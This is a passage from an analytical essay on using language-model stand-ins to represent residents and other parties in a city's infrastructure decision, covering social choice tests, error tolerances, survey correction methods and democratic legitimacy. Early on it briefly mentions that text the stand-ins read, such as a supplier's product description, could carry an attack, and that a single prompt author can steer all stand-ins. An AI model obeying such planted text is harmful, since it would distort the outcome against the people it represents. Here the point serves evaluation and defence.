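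The larger danger is that one author can influence every stand-in at once. Suppose the person who writes the city's prompt adds a sentence about rising electricity bills, and this moves 0.06 of each party's weight from coverage to cost saving. A then beats B by 0.589 to 0.587. No single stand-in looks badly wrong. A voter who wanted the same result would have had to persuade several people.

Outsiders may also be able to do this. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines the vulnerability of citizens' digital twins to attackers as a problem separate from their accuracy. Any text that the stand-ins read, such as a supplier's description of its own product, could carry an attack.

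A practical test is to let the operators, the residents and the regulator each write a version of the prompt that they would defend in public. If each version makes its author's favourite win, whoever writes the prompt determines the outcome. The city should also settle the prompt before anyone sees results, because an author who can try 20 wordings and keep one has far more influence than an author who writes only one.

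### When the model ignores everyone

In the extreme case, λ is zero for every party, and the model gives the same answers whatever people want. Suppose the city's procedure then always ranks the options A, B, C. It still meets many of the conditions.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Trading preferences between people changes nothing |
| No dictator | Yes | No person's preferences determine the ranking |
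| Independence | Yes | The order of two options never depends on preferences about a third |
| Monotonicity | Yes | More support for A cannot make it lose |
| Participation | Yes | Taking part makes no difference |
| Unanimity | No | A stays above B even if everyone prefers B |
| Neutrality | No | A wins even if A and B trade places in everyone's ranking |
| Non-imposition | No | B and C can never win |

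Non-imposition requires that every option can win under some set of preferences. The result here violates this condition, so it is called imposed.

Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, so a system that ignores people's input is not a dictatorship in his sense. Bachmann and colleagues say that one might regard such a system as "an even more extreme form of dictatorship", which is a fair political description. The operators' ranking (A, B, C) happens to match the result, but they are not a dictator, because the result would stay the same if they changed their minds. The power lies with whoever chose the model and wrote the prompt, and Arrow's framework does not represent that person.

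Anonymity is easy to misuse. If the stand-ins represent the operators well and the residents badly, the city could restore anonymity by making the operators' stand-in equally bad. Bachmann and colleagues note more generally that ignoring everyone satisfies anonymity vacuously. Neutrality can also be satisfied trivially. Mori notes that a rule that always declares every option equally good satisfies both conditions and fails only the requirement to follow unanimous preferences.

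An analyst can easily test for imposition by taking each option in turn, writing preference profiles in which every party strongly favours it, and checking that it wins. A procedure that fails this test should not be called a consultation, though passing shows only that the stand-ins respond to very clear instructions.

### Measuring how often a condition fails

A language model's answers vary and nobody can prove that it will always meet a condition, so a pass-or-fail test is of limited use. Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations instead. To measure participation, for example, they would take a set of cases, remove one party's input at a time, and record how often that party does at least as well by taking part. They apply this to AI systems that receive people's stated preferences. For stand-ins, the comparison has to use the real preferences of people who have also answered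 for themselves.

Unanimity is harder to measure when there are too many possible outcomes to list, as with a chatbot's responses. Bachmann and colleagues suggest two methods. An analyst can sample other possible outcomes and check whether everyone prefers one of them to the chosen outcome, or compare the chosen outcome with what the system would have produced without any input from the parties. If everyone prefers the outcome produced without input, the consultation has made things worse. The city has only three options, so it can check them all.

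Existing benchmarks of rational choice can miss a stand-in's failures. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) turned principles of economic rationality into multiple-choice questions and scored 14 language models on them. Such tests can detect cycles and sensitivity to irrelevant options. But the stand-in that made A win in the city could have scored perfectly, because its weights were coherent.

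The violation rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 trial decisions, all parties agree about a pair of options in only 40 of them, and the procedure contradicts the parties in 10 of those 40. The rate is 1% of all decisions, but the informative figure is 25%, the rate among decisions in which unanimity could have failed. With only 40 relevant cases, even finding no violations would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

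The rule itself may also cause violations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with two kinds of voters, who answered for themselves. A Bradley-Terry model that calculated scores from the options' features contradicted a unanimous preference in all 30 runs when it had 2,000 comparisons for each pair. The majority-based rule that Ge and colleagues proposed never did, with any amount of data. If the city measured only the results with stand-ins, it might blame them for the rule's own failures. It should also run the rule on people's own answers, and again on the same people's answers a week later, to see how much of the violation rate comes from the rule and how much from ordinary changes of mind.

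Bachmann and colleagues warn that these rates depend strongly on the cases tested. Almost any stand-in will look good on easy decisions, where one option is far ahead. The city should include close decisions and profiles in which the residents want something unusual in its test cases, and report the rate for each group separately.

Counting violations also gives them all equal weight. Residents gain 0.10 on their own scale if an error replaces B with C, but they lose 0.20 if it replaces B with A, and some districts may then remain without reliable power. The city should therefore record how much each party loses in each violation, as well as the number of violations.

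## Deciding whether a stand-in may be used

An organisation considering stand-ins has to settle whether their answers are accurate enough for the decision and whether anyone has authorised them to answer. Of these, it can measure only the accuracy. In the city, the question of using stand-ins arises only for the residents, because the operators and the regulator are organisations that can easily answer for themselves.

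### A procedure for testing accuracy

The order of the steps matters, because people who set the limits after seeing the results can always find limits that the stand-in meets.

1. State what the stand-in is for: whom it represents, which answers it will supply, how those answers will affect the decision, and what the organisation would do without it.
2. Fix the model, the prompt, the aggregation rule and the group weights. Write down which results would rule the stand-in out.
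3. Ask a random sample of the real group the same questions that the stand-ins will get. Have one stand-in answer for each person in the sample, without access to that person's answers. Ask some people twice, so that ordinary changes of mind don't count as the model's errors.
4. Compare the people with their stand-ins on weights, rankings and the final decision, for the whole group and for its main subgroups.
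5. Run the tests for social choice conditions, such as unanimity and equal treatment of options.
6. If the stand-in passes, use it only for the stated purpose, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Comparing individual answers is not enough, because predictions that are mostly right can still distort the collective result. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) studies online consultations in which thousands of people submit proposals. Nobody can vote on all of them, so software predicts the missing votes. In one illustration, 75% of the predictions are right, yet one proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40% because many of the wrong predictions fall on that proposal. The paper also tests prediction methods on four real consultations with about 90,000 participants and a million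 votes. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the collective result.

Equal accuracy for every group is not enough either. Suppose one district supports a first proposal and opposes a second, while another district wants the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both districts is equally wrong about each district, but its predictions show no disagreement between them. Lequeu and colleagues therefore take the model's largest error in predicting any group's approval rate for each proposal, then average these errors over all proposals. The city could do the same with its configurations and districts.

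### How large an error the decision can tolerate

How accurate the residents' stand-in has to be depends on how close the decision is. B scores 0.14 lower than A for the operators, 0.20 higher for the residents and 0.08 higher for the regulator. With equal group weights, B's lead is

(−0.14 + 0.20 + 0.08) / 3 = 0.14 / 3 = 0.0467.

If the stand-in understates the residents' preference for B over A by e, B's lead shrinks to (0.14 − e)/3, so A wins if e is more than 0.14. The faulty stand-in with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 understated that preference by 0.18 (0.02 instead of 0.20), so A won.

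For any option and any party, the limit is

largest tolerable error = winner's lead / group weight of the party represented.

The city has to check every rival to B. B leads C by 0.04, so C wins if the stand-in understates the residents' preference for C over B by more than 0.12. The allowable error also shrinks as a party's weight increases. If the residents have 0.6 of the group weight and the other two parties have 0.2 each, C leads B by only 0.016, and an error of 0.027 in the residents' preference could change the winner. A city that gives the residents more weight because they have the most at stake therefore needs a much more accurate stand-in for them.

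Some errors in the weights matter far more than others. Moving 0.1 of the residents' weight from coverage to cost saving lowers their preference for B over A by 0.08, but moving it from coverage to resilience lowers it by only 0.02. A shift of 0.175 from coverage to cost saving would make A and B tie. A shift from coverage to resilience would have to be 0.7 to do the same, which is impossible because the residents' weight on coverage is only 0.6.

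Before consulting residents, the city doesn't know their real scores, but it can apply the same formula to the stand-in's result. With the faulty stand-in, A leads B by 0.0133, so an error of 0.04 would be enough to overturn A's win. Unless the city has good reason to expect errors smaller than 0.04, it should not rely on the stand-in.

A sample of residents gives only an estimate of the error. Suppose the stand-ins of 50 residents understate their preference for B over A by 0.10 on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from about 0.045 to 0.155. The estimate is below the limit of 0.14, but the interval extends above it, so the city can't rule out that the stand-in would change the winner. With the same average and standard deviation from 100 residents, the interval would end at 0.139, just below the limit.

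The city could therefore decide in advance to reject the stand-in if the interval extends past the limit for any rival, if reordering the options changes the winner, or if the procedure reverses a preference that all the sampled residents share. It should also set a limit on the error in each district, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

### Correcting many simulated answers with a few human ones

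The same sample can be used to correct the stand-ins. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small number of real measurements with a large number of predictions. For an average, the formula is

corrected average = average of all stand-ins + (average of the sampled people − average of their own stand-ins).

Suppose 1,000 stand-ins for residents give coverage an average weight of 0.30. The city also asks 50 residents, whose average is 0.58, while the stand-ins for these same 50 people average 0.29. The stand-ins are therefore 0.29 too low on average, and the corrected figure is

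0.30 + (0.58 − 0.29) = 0.59.

Nearly all of this result comes from the 50 people, who give 0.58 without the stand-ins. The stand-ins add 0.01 because the model predicts slightly more concern for coverage among residents in general than among those in the sample.

The correction makes the average right in expectation however biased the model is, but it doesn't always make it more precise. The 95% margin of error is

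1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_f / N),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between people and their stand-ins, σ_f is the standard deviation of the stand-ins' answers, n is the number of people and N the number of stand-ins. Suppose the weights on coverage have a standard deviation of 0.20 among both people and stand-ins, with a correlation of 0.3 between a person's weight and their stand-in's. The 50 people alone give a margin of ±0.055. The corrected figure has a margin of ±0.067, so adding 1,000 stand-ins has made the estimate worse.

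*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the stand-ins' answers by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. The corrected average becomes λ × 0.30 + (0.58 − λ × 0.29). The city ignores the stand-ins if λ is 0 and uses the original formula if λ is 1. The best λ here is about 0.29, which gives 0.583 with a margin of ±0.053.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with real surveys. The researchers used 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, and simulated the other respondents in four ways. All the models were small or are now old. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. The original formula cut the error to between 7% and 19%, but the estimates were much less precise than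 those from the 100 people alone. With λ tuned, the error was 3% to 5%, and the estimates were as precise as if 1% to 7% more people had answered. The researchers also found that, when the number of human answers is fixed, most should be used for the correction rather than to train the model.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain why the gains are so small. With a very large number of well-calibrated predictions, n people give about the precision of

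n / (1 − R²)

people, where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model predicts. A correlation of 0.3 means an R² of 0.09, so the city's 50 residents would count as about 55. The 1,000 stand-ins are worth roughly five more interviews. On 83 outcomes from two American surveys, Wei and Zhu found gains of 7% to 12% from conventional prediction models trained on survey data, and smaller gains from language models.

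The method relies on several assumptions:

- The 50 people and the 1,000 profiles come from the same population. If the 50 are volunteers who care unusually strongly about power cuts, the correction will carry their views over to everyone. Profiles that someone made up don't meet this assumption, so the city needs real data on the residents' characteristics.
- The same model and prompt produce all the stand-ins' answers.
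- Nobody has used the 50 people's answers to train the model or improve the prompt. Otherwise the stand-ins would match those 50 unusually well, and the correction would be too small.
- The people's own answers are an acceptable record of what they want.

The correction also applies only to the figure the city calculates with it. A corrected average weight is suitable for a weighted sum. If the city decides by residents' votes, it has to correct the share of residents who rank each option first, because a correct average weight can still produce the wrong voting result. Neither correction makes any individual stand-in more accurate.

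### How many people a stand-in is worth

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error over many questions equals that of a random sample of r people. Sixteen language models estimated what percentage of a population would choose each answer. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, they were worth 7 to 49, probably because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

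Using more models hardly helped, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 respondents on the older surveys, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. An organisation therefore can't validate a stand-in by checking that another company's model agrees with it.

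Bang and colleagues show that adding a model worth r respondents to a sample of n people can give as much information as n + r people, if the analyst counts the model's estimate as r extra people. This holds on average over many questions but can go badly wrong on a single one. If the city counted its stand-ins as 23 extra residents, the weight on coverage would be (50 × 0.58 + 23 × 0.30)/73, or 0.49. The 50 residents alone gave 0.58, so pooling would have moved the estimate a long way towards the model's mistaken 0.30. In the study, a tenth of the questions caused half of the best model's squared error, and the researchers advise keeping full human samples for single high-stakes questions and for populations with little presence online. The city's decision is such a question, and its underserved districts may well be such a population.

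Simulating more residents wouldn't help, because it reduces only the random part of the error. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the 1,000 stand-ins alone would give coverage a weight of 0.30 ± 0.012, which looks precise but is far from what the residents said. To limit this false precision, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, take similar questions with known human answers and find the largest number of simulated answers for which the confidence intervals still contain the human average often enough. In the paper's June 2026 revision, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on American opinion questions, but no model was worth much more than 20 on school mathematics. These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Bang and colleagues, who calculate that a version of this measure gives roughly half as many respondents as theirs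 on the older surveys.

Existing human data can be worth much more than a model. For 44 poll questions that pollsters repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents. Bang and colleagues also found that the best model's estimates for 20 subgroups of Americans, such as women or Republicans, were worth 27 members of the subgroup on average, but 163 when the prompt included the real result for the whole population. A city with a good survey of all its residents might get a similar benefit for its underserved districts, but it would have to check, since models' training data contains far more about Republicans than about the residents of one city's outer districts.

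### Validity tests from economics

Economists who put a value on clean rivers or wildlife have a similar problem, because they have no market price to check people's stated values against. They developed tests for judging stated values without one. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these tests to language models, and the table adapts them to the city.

| Concept | Question | A test for the city |
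|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the question describe the choice clearly? | Ask a few residents to explain in their own words what they are choosing between |
| Theoretical validity | Do the answers move in the direction they should? | Raise C's coverage and nothing else; support for C must not fall |
| Convergent validity | Do different methods give the same result? | Compare weights from ratio questions with weights from choices between whole configurations |
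| Criterion validity | Do the answers match real behaviour? | Compare the stand-ins' votes on an earlier public project with the residents' own |
| Reliability | Do the answers survive repetition? | Repeat the questions, and repeat them again after each model update |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the format reward honest answers? | Remove any hint of which configuration the city prefers and see whether the answers change |
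| Consequentiality | Does it matter whether the answers count? | Describe the exercise as a test in one prompt and as the real decision in another |

Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey in which American households had voted on water-quality policies that would raise their taxes. Each model advised a household of four on how to vote, with the yearly tax ranging from $20 to $3,000. The basic test was whether support fell as the tax rose. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still recommended yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Two mid-range models failed a subtler test because they sometimes valued improvements to a whole region less than the same improvements to one local area within it.

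The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. But their answers implied values about four and six times as high as those of the real households. These tests are therefore a cheap way to reject a stand-in before paying for a human sample, but they can't replace the sample.

A stand-in also has a different job from an adviser. An adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made a mistake, but if residents would themselves pay less for it, a stand-in that answers consistently does not represent them accurately. The city may prefer the consistent answer, but then it is correcting the residents' judgement and should tell them so.

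### Can a stand-in have the authority to speak for people?

Even if a stand-in predicted every resident's answer perfectly, the residents could still object that nobody had asked them. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) accept that AI representatives might one day follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians, but they advise against using them in formal democratic decisions. They judge such proposals by six democratic values: people's equal standing, their control over those who act for them, the good of taking part, the losers' willingness to accept the result, the chance to change one another's minds, and the better decisions that many people can reach together.

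On this view, taking part in politics has value in itself, and nobody can develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine. How much this matters in the city depends on what the stand-in replaces. Residents who would never have come to a meeting lose little by having a stand-in, but if the city cancels the meeting because it has stand-ins, everyone loses a chance to take part.

Lazar and Manuali also object that a model trained on a survey treats people's preferences as fixed. Residents might change their minds after hearing the operators explain what wider coverage does to the network, and the operators might change theirs after hearing residents describe an evening without power. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further and argue that a group has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it. If they are right, even a perfect match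 with a survey shows only that the stand-in reproduces one procedure's result. They recommend using AI-generated representations of collective opinion to guide further discussion, and warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions already taken.

The argument about losers is less convincing as Lazar and Manuali present it. They developed it for systems in which a language model writes the collective decision itself, so that nobody can inspect how it combined people's views, and then extended it to AI representatives. The city can publish its weighted sum for anyone to check. But residents can't check why their stand-in preferred A, whereas someone who votes and loses at least knows that the ballot contained their own choice.

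Another danger is artificial inclusion, in which an organisation counts a group as consulted although only a model has answered for it. If a report has no column for residents, readers can see that they are missing, but filling that column with stand-in answers hides the gap and removes the pressure to ask residents themselves. The groups that are hardest to reach are the most likely to be treated this way.

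The case for stand-ins is strongest where someone else already casts people's votes without asking them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes how mutual fund managers vote on behalf of millions of small investors while knowing little about what each one wants. Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. Another proposal would have about 150 randomly selected investors meet and write guidelines for the fund. The paper instead proposes an AI representative for each investor, built from that person's stated preferences. The fund would add up the predicted votes, weighted by how much each person had invested.

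The investor would get a notice of each vote and the reasons for it, and could correct the representative or change its instructions. This would give most investors more influence than a manager's guess does. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the models may represent some groups less accurately, that responsibility for a misrepresented vote is legally unclear, and that people who delegate every decision may lose the ability to make them.

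The 2% figure is also a problem for the proposal. People who won't choose from a short menu of policies may not spend time instructing a representative or reading its notices. If the fund enrolled them automatically, it couldn't tell from their silence whether the representative was right. The researchers hope that representatives could eventually vote as investors would with more time and knowledge. Nobody can observe that better-informed vote, so if an investor disagrees with the prediction, the investor's own answer has to count. The comparison with the city is imperfect, because an unhappy investor can sell their shares in the fund, while a resident can't easily leave the power network.

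### Four uses with different requirements

How much accuracy and consent a stand-in needs depends on what it does.

Using stand-ins to help draft questions requires the least justification. The city can test a questionnaire on them to find confusing wording or a missing objective. Real residents will answer the final version, so a poor suggestion wastes only a little time. Nobody has to consent, because the stand-ins' answers don't count as anyone's views.

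Stand-ins can also look for problem cases, such as a configuration that would leave a clinic without backup power. Engineers or residents can check each case, so false alarms do little harm. The danger is that stand-ins will miss a problem, so the city should never treat their lack of objections as evidence of safety, especially since models rarely oppose proposals outright.

Filling gaps in a human survey requires the sample, the correction and the margin test, because the simulated answers affect the result. If some residents answered only half the questions, the city can estimate the missing answers, but it should report how many it estimated and show the result without them. It should also tell those residents in advance that it may do this. Avoiding the gaps is better where possible. Bang and colleagues compared two ways of using 50 interviews per question, with the best model supplementing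 the answers. Asking 50 people every question was equivalent to 81 respondents per question overall, while asking 100 people half the questions and predicting the rest was equivalent to 72.

A stand-in needs authority as well as accuracy to cast a binding vote, and only the person it represents can give it that authority. At a minimum, that person should choose to have a stand-in, read and approve the priorities it will follow, see its vote before it counts, and have enough time to change or withdraw the vote. If they never respond, the city should record an abstention. A stand-in built from the description "a resident of an underserved district" therefore can't cast a binding vote, however accurate it is, because no resident has authorised it and none can overrule it.

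Someone also has to answer for mistakes. A language model can't lose its position or explain itself at a public hearing, so the city should name an official who is responsible for the stand-ins and has the power to suspend them. That official needs a record of the model version, the prompt and every answer. The version can be hard to establish for commercial models. Alexander and Kling could access the two newest models in their study only under undated names, so the same name might later refer to a different model. Unless the supplier can guarantee that the model the city tested is the one that will vote, the city can't rely on its tests.
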